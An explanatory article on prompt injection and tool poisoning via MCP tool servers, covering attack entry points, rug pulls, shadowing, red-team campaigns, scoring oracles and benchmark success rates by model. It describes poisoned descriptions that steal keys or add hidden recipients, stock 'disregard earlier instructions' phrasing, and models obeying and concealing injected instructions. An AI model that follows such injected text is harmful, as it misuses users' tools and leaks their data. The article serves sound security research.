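# How language models differ in their vulnerability to attacks through tool servers

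## How a model uses a tool server, and where an attack enters

A large language model, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so developers connect it to tool servers, which are programs that offer functions such as reading a file, querying a database or adding a calendar entry. The model writes a request to use a function, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Most tool servers in the security literature follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By May 2026 it had become the de facto standard for such connections, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency.

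A tool server sends the model text, which the model reads alongside the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions are whose. An attacker who controls some of that text can add instructions to it, and a model that follows them will act with the user's tools and permissions. How often this works depends heavily on the model. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the same 45 attack scenarios against 18 models and found success rates from 0.4% for the most resistant model to 49.7% for the least.

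### Host, client, server and model

The official documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists three participants, none of which is the model. The *host* is the application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The *server* is the program that offers tools. The *client* is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to a single server. If Visual Studio Code connects to one server for the error-monitoring service Sentry and another for the local file system, it creates two clients. The program is called a server wherever it runs. In this example, the file-system server runs on the user's own computer and the Sentry server runs on Sentry's.

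The model exchanges text only with the host, never directly with a server. MCP covers the traffic between client and server, but does not specify how an application uses its model or manages the text it gives the model. So the host controls how a server's text is laid out for the model and whether it is checked first. In practice, much of this depends on the agent framework, the code library that a developer uses to build the host.

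One design principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation and enforces these boundaries. This can work fully for network messages, so that a weather server receives only requests about the weather. But text from all the servers enters the model's *context*, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. Several of the attacks below depend on this shared context.

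### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a user's host connects to two servers. The user's employer runs the first, a calendar server with two tools, `list_events` and `create_event`. The second is a small third-party server with one tool, `get_holidays`, which returns the public holidays of a given country. The user asks to book half an hour with a colleague, Dana, on Thursday afternoon.

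1. **The servers list their tools.** This happens when the host connects, before the user types anything. Each client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for every tool. The schema is a formal statement of the parameters that the tool accepts. It contains prose too: in a sample listing from the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a weather tool has a parameter called `location`, with a description of its own that asks for a city name or zip code.
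2. **The descriptions enter the model's context.** The host merges the tools of all its servers into one registry and shows it to the model. (Hosts with many servers may load tools progressively instead of all at once.) The model now has three tools before it, two from the employer and one from a stranger, in the same format.
3. **The model emits a call.** It works out that it needs Thursday's appointments first, and writes a structured piece of text with the name `list_events` and a date as the argument. Nothing has happened yet in the outside world.
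4. **The framework executes the call.** The host intercepts the text, finds the server to which the tool belongs and sends it a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code. A host can ask the user for permission at this point, and the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to refuse.
5. **The result returns to the context.** The server sends back the day's events, and the host appends them to the conversation. The model reads that three o'clock is free and emits a second call, `create_event`, with Dana's address among the arguments.

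Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model has no more calls to make and answers the user in ordinary prose.

The registry can also change while the host is running. When a server adds or modifies a tool, it can notify subscribed clients. The client then usually requests the list again, and the host updates what the model sees. This helps honest developers, but it is also relevant to one of the attacks below.

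### Three places where a server's text reaches the model

The model receives text from the server at two points in this sequence, the listing and the result. The listing contains two kinds of text, so Shaikh and Montaruli distinguish three entry points for an attack and match each to a stage of the model's work.

| Entry point | When the text arrives | Stage at which it takes effect | A hostile version in the calendar case |
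|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | At connection, before any request | Planning: which tools to call, and in what order | The description of `get_holidays` includes a rule about calendar invitations |
| Parameter schema | In the same listing | Filling in the arguments of a call | `get_holidays` has an extra parameter whose description asks for the titles of the user's appointments |
| Tool result | After a call has run | Reading results and deciding what to do next | The notes field of an event contains a request to the assistant |

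Entry points match stages only approximately. A tool's description stays in the context for as long as the host keeps the tool loaded, so a sentence in it can also, much later, affect the arguments of a call or how the model reads a result. MCP has other channels, including prompt templates that a server can supply and *resources*, which are data for the application to read. But the description is the most studied channel. Shaikh and Montaruli aimed 26 of their 45 scenarios at it because it was the only entry point that every framework in their test exposed.

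An attack text that works at one entry point may be useless at another. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions for 45 real MCP servers. When Wang and colleagues took attack texts written for tool results in earlier benchmarks and put them into descriptions, the success rate fell to nearly 0%. They attribute this to the form of the texts. A bare command can work in a result because the model reads it mid-task, when it is about to decide on its next step. In a description, the same command is one static statement among many, and nothing indicates when it applies. The descriptions that did work also specified when to take the action and included a plausible reason for it. A model's resistance at one entry point is therefore weak evidence about its resistance at the others.

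### The attack types and their origin

These attacks are all forms of *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker tries to redirect a model by hiding instructions in content it reads while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches web pages or emails for its model, outsiders can also put instructions in the model's input. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built themselves.

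They distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker plants text on a web page or in a code repository and waits for an application to retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends the text, for example in an email to a person whose assistant will process it. They argued, by analogy with ordinary computer security, that once a model treats retrieved text as a possible source of instructions, processing untrusted text comes close to running untrusted code. One threat they sketched was a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and mails the data out. This was mostly a projection at the time, but a user can now assemble such an assistant by connecting a host to two or three tool servers.

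*Tool poisoning* is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's own name, description or parameter schema. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the name on 1 April 2025 in *MCP Security Notification*, which reported two experiments with the code editor Cursor. In the first, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained hidden instructions to read a configuration file and a private login key and pass their contents along in a spare parameter. Cursor's agent followed the instructions. The editor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary in which the stolen key was not visible.

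Later that month, another security firm, Trail of Bits, described the same weakness in *Jumping the line* and called it "line jumping". Its researchers stressed that a poisoned description enters the model's context as soon as the server connects. Asking for the user's consent before a tool runs therefore does not protect against the attack, because the poisoned tool never has to run. In their demonstration, the description made a false claim about the user's operating system, which led the model to add a harmful prefix to commands it proposed for unrelated purposes. They reported that the attack worked in the applications they tried, including Claude Desktop. Isolating the servers from each other did not prevent it either, because the model applied the instruction in one server's description when it used another server.

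Both disclosures demonstrated that the attack could succeed against particular products in the spring of 2025. Neither gave success rates, so they can't be used to compare models.

The meaning of "indirect prompt injection" is not quite settled in the literature. Wang and colleagues, like Invariant Labs, call tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. But when they compare benchmarks, they use the term only for attacks in tool results, and treat tool poisoning as a separate attack that comes before execution. A paper that reports low rates for "indirect prompt injection" may therefore not have tested tool descriptions.

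Two further types concern the identity of a tool.

*Later redefinition of a trusted tool*, which security researchers usually call a "rug pull", happens when a user inspects and approves a harmless tool and the server later sends a different description under the same name. Invariant Labs compared this to software packages whose owners upload a clean version first and a harmful one later. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server ran alongside a server for the messaging service WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a benign description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use, which led the model to expose the user's message data from the honest WhatsApp server. The NSA also notes that many implementations let an approved server change its capabilities or its access to data without asking the user again.

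*Imitation of another server's tool* exploits the fact that tools on different servers can share a name. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. It advises hosts to tell them apart, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of each name, and warns that the names servers give themselves may not be unique either. A hostile server can offer its own `create_event` to try to intercept calls that the user meant for the employer's calendar. The model may have done nothing wrong in such a case, because it called `create_event` with sensible arguments and the host delivered the call to the wrong server.

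*Shadowing* is similar to imitation, but the hostile server gives instructions about the other tool instead of copying it. Invariant Labs' second experiment used shadowing. The description of a tool for adding numbers contained false rules for a trusted email tool from another server, and Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Some authors use "shadowing" for both kinds of attack.

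### A malicious server and an honest relay

An attacker can get these texts to the model in two quite different ways.

The attacker may run the server. Throughout their study, Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker who controls the descriptions, parameter schemas and results of one server but cannot influence the user's messages, the framework's code or the model's weights. The attacker gets in by publishing a server that the victim installs.

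In the calendar case, suppose the attacker wrote the holiday server and wants an outside address on the guest list of the user's meetings. The attacker adds a rule to the description of `get_holidays` that invitations must include this address, and gives an official-sounding reason. The user asks for half an hour with Dana and never mentions holidays, but the model has the rule in its context when it plans the booking. If it follows the rule, it calls `create_event` on the employer's legitimate calendar server and invites both Dana and the outside address. The holiday tool has not run, so a log of tool calls would show only the employer's tools.

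It matters here that the hostile server is not the calendar server, because the operator of a malicious calendar server could add the guest in its own code, without persuading any model. Poisoning a description helps an attacker when it gives access to the user's files or other servers' tools, which the hostile server cannot reach on its own.

The other route does not require the attacker to run a server. Suppose neither server in the example is malicious, but the attacker sends the user a meeting invitation for Thursday with a request to the assistant in the notes field. When the model calls `list_events`, the calendar server correctly returns Thursday's events, including the notes. If the model follows the request, it adds the outside address when it books the meeting with Dana. In April 2025, the security news site The Hacker News described an equivalent attack by email, in which an attacker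 sends hidden instructions to forward sensitive mail to a Gmail user whose assistant reads the inbox through a tool server.

On the project's blog, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe how researchers demonstrated such a chain with a hostile Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. They regard the code-execution tool as the decisive link, since a single injected instruction can make any agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether or not MCP is involved. In their view, MCP makes such chains easier to put together. Users combine tools from several servers in one session, so the danger of a tool that searches email, for example, depends on what else the model can reach in that session.

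An attacker with a hostile server can use all three entry points, but somebody has to install the server. An attacker who goes through an honest relay controls only the tool result, but needs only an email address. Vetting a server before installation, or checking later that its descriptions have not changed, may catch the malicious holiday tool. Neither check detects the malicious calendar invitation, because the calendar server is legitimate and its descriptions are accurate.

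### Two kinds of failure

In every case so far except imitation, the attack works because the model follows instructions in text that it should have treated as information. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the disclosures of April 2025, classed this as a *confused deputy* problem, an old category of security flaw in which a program with legitimate authority lets an outsider direct how that authority is used.

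A tool server can also be vulnerable because its own code accepts input that it should reject. Suppose the employer's calendar server takes the date in a `list_events` call and pastes it unchecked into an operating system command. Anyone who can get a specially crafted date into that call can run commands on the server. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls, but programmers may not comply. The NSA reports that attackers could run arbitrary commands through open-source MCP software that passed on tool parameters without cleaning them.

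One way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether the server should refuse the same call if a short script sent it instead of the model. If it should, the fault is in the server, and fixing its code protects users of every model. In the case of the extra guest on Dana's meeting, the server should carry out the call, because `create_event` with two guests is a valid request. The fault lies in the model's decision to make the call, and a different model given the same text may decide differently.

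The failures can also combine. A hostile invitation might lead the model to pass the malformed date to the poorly written server. In that case, either a more resistant model or a better-written server would have prevented the damage. A test that compares models only by the final damage will therefore count attacks the server stopped as evidence that the model is safe.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a model's vulnerability is the *attack success rate* (ASR). In its simplest form it is a fraction:

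ASR = successful attacks ÷ attacks counted

If a tester runs the poisoned holiday description against a model 50 times and the outside address ends up on the guest list in 6 of those runs, the ASR is 6 ÷ 50, or 12%. The tester has to decide before the runs what counts as a success, which here is a `create_event` call that includes the outside address.

The ASR depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. Shaikh and Montaruli recorded 2,113 cases in which an attack succeeded and 7,102 in which the model resisted, for an overall ASR of 22.9%. They left out 237 runs that ended in errors and 268 that they had to skip; including those would have lowered the figure to 21.7%. Wang and colleagues divide by valid outputs only, because some models often produce garbled tool calls and so seldom carry out any instruction correctly, including an attacker's. If every garbled run counted as a failed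 attack, such a model would look more secure than a competent model that reads the same text and sometimes obeys it.

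## How a red-team campaign is run and scored

In a *red-team campaign*, testers attack a system to measure how it fails. Besides choosing the denominator for the attack success rate, they must decide what the attacker controls and sees, what the scenario looks like, where the attack texts come from, how to configure the model and what counts as a success. Each choice can raise or lower the rate even when the model stays the same.

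Two campaigns illustrate most of these choices. Shaikh and Montaruli ran fixed attack texts with mcpvenom, their open-source test program. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a three-week public competition, hosted by the AI security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people attacked 13 models for prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules and results. Besides tool servers, the Arena covered coding agents and agents that operate a graphical interface.

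### What the attacker controls and sees

The attacker in mcpvenom controls everything the hostile server sends, but writes it in advance and never sees how the target responds. Arena participants controlled only a passage in one email, file, web page or tool result, but they could read the whole conversation before their text appeared. They could also see which tools the agent had already used, though not those tools' full definitions. They knew the exact action they had to provoke, saw the agent's response and could try again.

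All of this raises the success rate. A real attacker would seldom know, for instance, the internal identifier of the email they want to tamper with. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound applies only to the attacker's knowledge, since participants with more time might have found more attacks. The rules also excluded attacks that build up over several turns.

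Access to the model itself varies too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the finished text. More access can only help an attacker, who can ignore whatever isn't useful. Outside testers of commercial models usually see only the text.

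An attack's route also affects how often it succeeds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier contest on the same platform, reports average success rates of 27.1% for attacks through outside data and 5.7% for attacks that addressed the agent directly. The two groups of attacks did not have identical goals, so the route may not explain the whole gap.

### The scenario

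Every Arena scenario consists of a harmless user task, a place for the attacker's text, a forbidden action and criteria for success. The organisers wrote the opening of the conversation, and the model takes over for one turn, during which it can make several tool calls. They chose forbidden actions close to the agent's current work. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Such an action is probably harder for a model to recognise as foreign than an unrelated one, which would raise the attack success rate, but Dziemian and colleagues did not vary how closely the actions were related to the task.

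The available tools also limit what an attack can achieve. Shaikh and Montaruli connected each host to a hostile server and to a benign one with five tools, three for handling files and two for making web requests. They planted a secret in a folder. Without the web tools, fewer attacks could have sent the secret anywhere, however the model responded.

Attack success also depends on how specific the user's request is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for tool-using agents, by how much the user left open. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let the agent choose the action, for instance by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. The rates for the two more specific kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. A test suite of precise requests will therefore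 understate the attack success rate for users who delegate loosely.

### Fixed texts, automated search and human attackers

Fixed attack texts are easy to run and identical for every model, so they are convenient for comparing models, but their results become less reliable over time. Test designers usually keep the texts that worked on the models of the day. Developers can then train later models on those texts or similar ones, and train filters to recognise the wording. This lowers the measured success rate even if a reworded attack would still work. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that their own suite has this problem. Its 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, so a low rate may partly reflect the model's training data.

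An old attack suite can also make a defence look effective when the model already resists the attacks. Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, and it succeeded 0.3% of the time. The success rate would have been close to zero with any filter added.

An *adaptive attack* changes in response to the target, searching for the text that this particular target handles worst. It therefore generally finds more failures than the fixed suite, which uses texts chosen in advance. In AutoDojo, a language model reads the scores of earlier attempts and proposes a new text, the text is tested to see how often it succeeds, and the cycle repeats six times. Ma and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, a filter that screens tool results for injected instructions. The fixed attack never succeeded, but the adapted one succeeded in 28.0% of cases.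 With the same filter on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from zero to only 4.6%, so no standard correction can convert a fixed-text rate into an adaptive one.

Against some weak defences, the adapted attack scored lower than the fixed one, because Ma and colleagues required each new text to differ from all the starting texts. A tester interested in the worst case should run both attacks and use the higher score.

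Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Participants in a human competition succeeded in all of those scenarios, but that result combines the attempts of more than 500 people. The results can't be used to rank the defences, let alone the underlying models, because the team used different benchmarks and picked the attack it expected to work best in each case.

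Adaptive testing is expensive, and limiting it to save money can bias the results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50.0% against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. But the testers used only 40 cases per model, drawn from those they already knew to be vulnerable. That selection raises the success rate, separately from any effect of adaptation.

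A failed search, however, may only mean that the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, describes an attempt to use a published attack program that learns from its successes. Against most configurations, the program had none. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness."

If an attacker is persistent enough, the success rate may no longer distinguish between models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test, which did not involve tool servers, where an automated attacker kept revising its approach to extract secrets from a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all of the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed all of them, so the three models differed only in the number of rounds needed.

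### The model's settings

Providers often filter a model's inputs or outputs. The Arena's organisers asked vendors to switch these filters off, which isolates the model but gives a higher attack success rate than customers of the filtered service would face. In some of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs with Claude Fable 5, a filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. They excluded these runs as errors, and the model's rate was 0.4%. Counting its errors as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, though a blocked request is not really a successful attack.

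Many models can also write out intermediate reasoning, or "thinking", before they answer. The Arena disabled thinking for all but three models, to be fair to models without this feature. Whether thinking makes models more or less vulnerable is uncertain. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with thinking and 35% without.

A model can also respond differently when it receives the same text twice. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole suite twice, the overall rate differed by 0.1 percentage points, but 6.5% of the individual verdicts changed. One run is therefore adequate for an average over thousands of cases but weak evidence about any single case. The Arena scored each attack once, and some successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Scoring each attack once raises the number of scenarios counted as broken if a single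 lucky success is enough.

### Four ways to decide that an attack succeeded

The *oracle* is the rule or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose again that an attacker wants to add an outside address to the guest list of the user's meeting with Dana. A tester could look for four kinds of evidence.

| Oracle | Evidence in the calendar case | Counts too many when | Counts too few when |
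|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tool call | The transcript contains a `create_event` call with the outside address | The call never ran | The model reached the same end by a call that the pattern does not cover |
| Model as judge | A second model reads the transcript and concludes that the assistant obeyed the attacker | The judge takes talk about an action for the action | The judge overlooks one call in a long transcript |
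| Execution log | The calendar server's log shows that it processed the call | The call ran but had no harmful effect | The harm occurred on a system without a log |
| Canary | The invitation arrives in a mailbox that the tester monitors | The message arrived but contained nothing secret | The test tools cannot send anything |

The first oracle takes little compute and is repeatable, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it matches. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a campaign in which the scoring program reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern matchers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts on a model succeed. The matcher flags 18 of these and 294 of the 980 harmless replies, so it reports a success rate of 31% instead of 2%. If half the attempts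 on a second model succeed, the matcher reports 60%, and the 25-fold difference between the models shrinks to about twofold. Matching the name and arguments of a tool call avoids most of these false positives, because a refusal normally contains no call.

A model acting as judge can assess things that pattern matching cannot, such as whether the final reply hides what happened, but its reliability varies. In *SynChain* (2026), human reviewers who had not seen the judge's verdicts checked 100 runs and agreed with it on 96. In the other four, the judge had counted a success where the humans saw none. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a program first inspects the final state of the device, and the judge rules only on the unclear runs; a human expert agreed with it on 70 of 76. In *TAMAS* (2025), the judge's score against human labels was 100% for prompt injection but 75% for a type of attack in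 which several agents contradict each other. A judge's accuracy on one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

The judge is also a language model reading text that the attacker may have influenced. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single token (a word or part of one) could reverse a judge's verdict, with false-positive rates of up to 80%. This weakness matters most in adaptive campaigns, where a search program rewarded by the judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes a less laborious check by a second model that does not see the first verdict, though it can also make mistakes.

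Human review can also bias the count of successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest in which an automated judge ruled first and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had little reason to appeal rulings in their favour, so appeals probably added more successes than they removed.

### The Arena's two judges

The Arena used a *tool judge* and a model judge together. The tool judge is a program that checks whether the agent performed the forbidden action. For an agent with tools, it compares the function name and arguments with the expected call. For a coding agent, it looks for a particular command or a change to particular files. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, it looks for a particular action on the screen.

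The *prompt judge* is a language model that rates the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion is always concealment, which means the reply must not reveal the injected instruction or the harmful action. Another might require the agent to give the user a false reason for what it did. The judge sees the conversation without the attacker's text or the agent's private reasoning. An attack must pass on every criterion. Dziemian and colleagues say that scores must exceed 7, but their sample rubrics label a 7 as a success, so it is unclear whether an exact 7 passes. They took the threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data.

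Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 only the tool judge and 2 only the prompt judge.

The second judge's concealment rule lowers the rate considerably, and by different amounts for different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the rule. Of the attempts in which Claude Opus 4.5 performed the action, only about a quarter met it.

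Requiring concealment for an attack to count as successful makes sense if the user can still undo the damage after an honest reply, but it makes less sense for stolen data. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures in mcpvenom, the model said it had found a prompt injection and then carried out the attacker's call anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli counted those runs as successful attacks, but the Arena's concealment rule would probably have classed them as failed attacks.

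### Three levels of evidence in mcpvenom

Shaikh and Montaruli combined a check on tool calls with a canary. Their unit is the *cell*, which is one scenario run with one model in one agent framework. The 45 scenarios, 18 models and 12 frameworks made 9,720 cells, of which 9,215 received a verdict.

The *intent oracle* searches the arguments of tool calls for the address of a monitored web server or for the planted secret. It checks the hostile server's log as well as the transcript, because several frameworks obscure tool names in the transcript. Its name is misleading, because a cell counts as resistant if the model writes a call but the framework never sends it. The *execution oracle* checks whether the monitored server received a request during the run. A cell counts as vulnerable if either oracle finds evidence.

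| Evidence required | Cells | Share of 9,215 |
|---|---|---|
| Either oracle finds evidence | 2,113 | 22.9% |
| A request reached the monitored server | 742 | 8.1% |
| The request contained the secret | 255 | 2.8% |

The runs are the same in every row, yet the strictest rule gives a rate about eight times lower than the loosest.

The figures of 8.1% for network contact and 2.8% for loss are lower bounds, because they count only what the test could prove. In 1,067 of the vulnerable cells, the model put the monitored address into a call to a tool on the hostile server. Those tools were stubs, which recorded the call and returned a prepared answer without sending anything. Only the honest server's web tools could reach the monitored server and leave a request in its log. A real attacker would have supplied a working tool, and would have received the call's arguments in any case, because they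 go to the attacker's own server. If each of these cells had led to a request, the figure for network contact would have been 19.6%.

Another 290 vulnerable cells had no request because the attacker only instructed the model to read a planted file. In the remaining 14, the model used a tool that the scenario had ruled out. The 22.9% therefore measures how often the model obeyed in a way that took effect, and it combines acts that differ in severity.

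This figure also depends on how certain cells are counted. In 250 cells, the framework Pydantic AI rejected a duplicate tool name before the model had read anything, and these count as resistant. Without them, the rate would be 23.6%. Depending on how one treats the cells that ended in errors, the rate lies between 22.4% and 24.9%. The verdicts seem reliable, since Shaikh and Montaruli reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed one. But their oracles check only for data theft, so they could miss an attack that corrupted the user's files.

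### The unit counted

Arena participants could try a text and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. The rate per submission is higher, at 12.8%, because participants had already discarded most of their failures.

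A campaign can also be scored by the share of scenarios that attackers break at least once. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke 13 of its 37 scored scenarios. The share of broken scenarios can only rise as a campaign goes on, so it depends heavily on how long the attackers keep trying.

The number of attempts allowed has a similar effect in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, where the organisers replayed successful attacks from their contest, filtered for quality with a stricter judge. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. A newcomer without these selected attacks would need more tries. The success rate per attempt is the relevant figure for someone worried about a single hostile email, while the share of scenarios broken is more informative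 when an attacker can send a hundred.

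## Fixed test suites: which models fall for which attacks

When every model faces the same prepared attacks, testers can see which attacks work on each model as well as how many. A model's *attack profile* is the success rate of each type of attack against it. Profiles matter because users face some types of attack more than others. Someone who installs only vetted servers but lets an assistant read email from strangers has more reason to worry about instructions in tool results than about poisoned tool descriptions.

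Three test suites from 2025 show which models fall for which attacks. *MCPTox* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks through tool descriptions. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also covers attacks through parameters and results. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds attacks inside the host and through the user's own request.

| | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench | MCP-SafetyBench |
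|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,348 | 2,000 | 245 |
| Attack types | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Models | 16, four of them with reasoning both on and off | 10 | 13 |
| Evidence of success | The tool call that the model writes | Changes in the workspace, or a logged argument | A check for the trace each attack should leave |
| Lowest rate | 5.1% (Qwen3-14b, reasoning off) | 19.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 29.8% (Qwen3-235B) |
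| Highest rate | 72.8% (o1-mini) | 60.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 48.2% (o4-mini) |

Rates in different columns are not comparable, because the attacks and the scoring differ.

### Three templates for a poisoned description

For each test case in MCPTox, Wang and colleagues added one poisoned tool to the tool list of a real server. The 45 servers had 353 legitimate tools in total. Language models drafted the cases, and the team checked them by hand. They report 1,348 cases, but their counts by template add up to 1,497.

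The poisoned tool only supplies the instruction. An attack succeeds when the model calls one of the server's legitimate tools on the attacker's behalf, in one of three ways:

- *Function hijacking with an explicit trigger.* The user asks for something the poisoned tool claims to do, such as telling the time, and its description demands that the model first read a private key.
- *Function hijacking with an implicit trigger.* The description sets a rule for other tools, for example that the model must read the key before any file operation.
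- *Parameter tampering.* The description sets a rule that changes one argument of a call the user did ask for, such as the recipient of an email.

The holiday server that adds a guest to every meeting uses parameter tampering. This template had the highest average success rate, 46.7%, and implicit hijacking had the lowest, 26.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that tampering is harder to notice because the call itself is the one the user wanted. For some models the gap was much larger. With the basic wording, 34.6% of the tampering attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 1.9% of the implicit hijacking attacks, so a suite with only implicit hijacking would have made the model look almost immune.

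Small changes in wording also affect the results. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with one of two stock phrases before the malicious instruction. The first marks the instruction as important, and the second tells the model to disregard earlier instructions. The average rate rose by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, but the rates for individual models changed much more, in both directions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate for parameter tampering fell from 47.7% to 6.4% with the first phrase, perhaps because the phrase made the attack easier to recognise, and rose to 53.7% with the second. On Llama 3.1 70B, the first phrase raised the rate for explicit triggers from 17.5% to 46.2%. A model's profile therefore describes its response to particular texts, and another text of the same type may give a different result.

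When an attack in MCPTox fails, the model has seldom recognised it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of its valid outputs. In most failed attacks, the model carried on with the user's task, and in 18.9% it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these calls as failed attacks because calling an unfamiliar tool is less stealthy, but, as with the stub tools in mcpvenom, the arguments would still reach a real attacker.

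A model's vulnerability can also depend on the harm the attacker wants. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted 32 poisoned descriptions into six kinds of harm and checked a sandbox for the effects. Qwen3 32B ran unauthorised commands in 15% of runs but inserted malicious code in 96%. Some of the published rates, such as 99.8%, are impossible with the 160 runs each model had, so only large gaps like this one are informative.

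### Twelve attack types in MCP Security Bench

Zhang and colleagues collected 304 working tools from a public catalogue of MCP servers and made 405 hostile versions by altering names, descriptions, parameters or results. The user tasks are everyday requests, such as finding a national park with hiking trails. The attacker's goals include planting a login key, copying or changing a phone number, and stopping a process. The tools actually run during the tests, and the testers inspect the workspace afterwards to see whether, for instance, the phone number has changed.

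Five attack types stand alone:

- *Prompt injection*, which in this suite means instructions in a tool's description.
- *Out-of-scope parameter*: the tool asks for information that it does not need.
- *User impersonation*: instead of a result, the tool returns a message that claims to be a new request from the user.
- *False error*: the tool returns an error message, according to which the model must follow certain instructions to get its result.
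- *Retrieval injection*: an honest tool reads a file in which the attacker has planted instructions.

Three further techniques lure the model to a hostile tool but do no damage by themselves. *Name collision* gives the hostile tool almost the same name as a legitimate one, *preference manipulation* adds praise to the hostile tool's description, and *tool transfer* uses one tool's result to send the model to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested them in five combinations with the attacks above. Two more combinations pair prompt injection with a hostile result, bringing the total to twelve attack types.

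This table gives the success rates of four attack types on six of the ten models, and each model's average over all twelve types.

| Model | Prompt injection | Out-of-scope parameter | User impersonation | False error | Average of 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 36.3% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 98.8% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
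| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 93.8% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 65.6% | 85.3% | 60.9% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini had opposite weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini obeyed 91.8% of the false user messages but almost never followed instructions in a description. GPT-5 followed almost half of the descriptions and ignored nearly all of the false user messages. Both attack texts claim to come from the user, so a false claim of identity alone doesn't explain GPT-5's pattern. The difference must come from where the text appears or from the rest of its wording.

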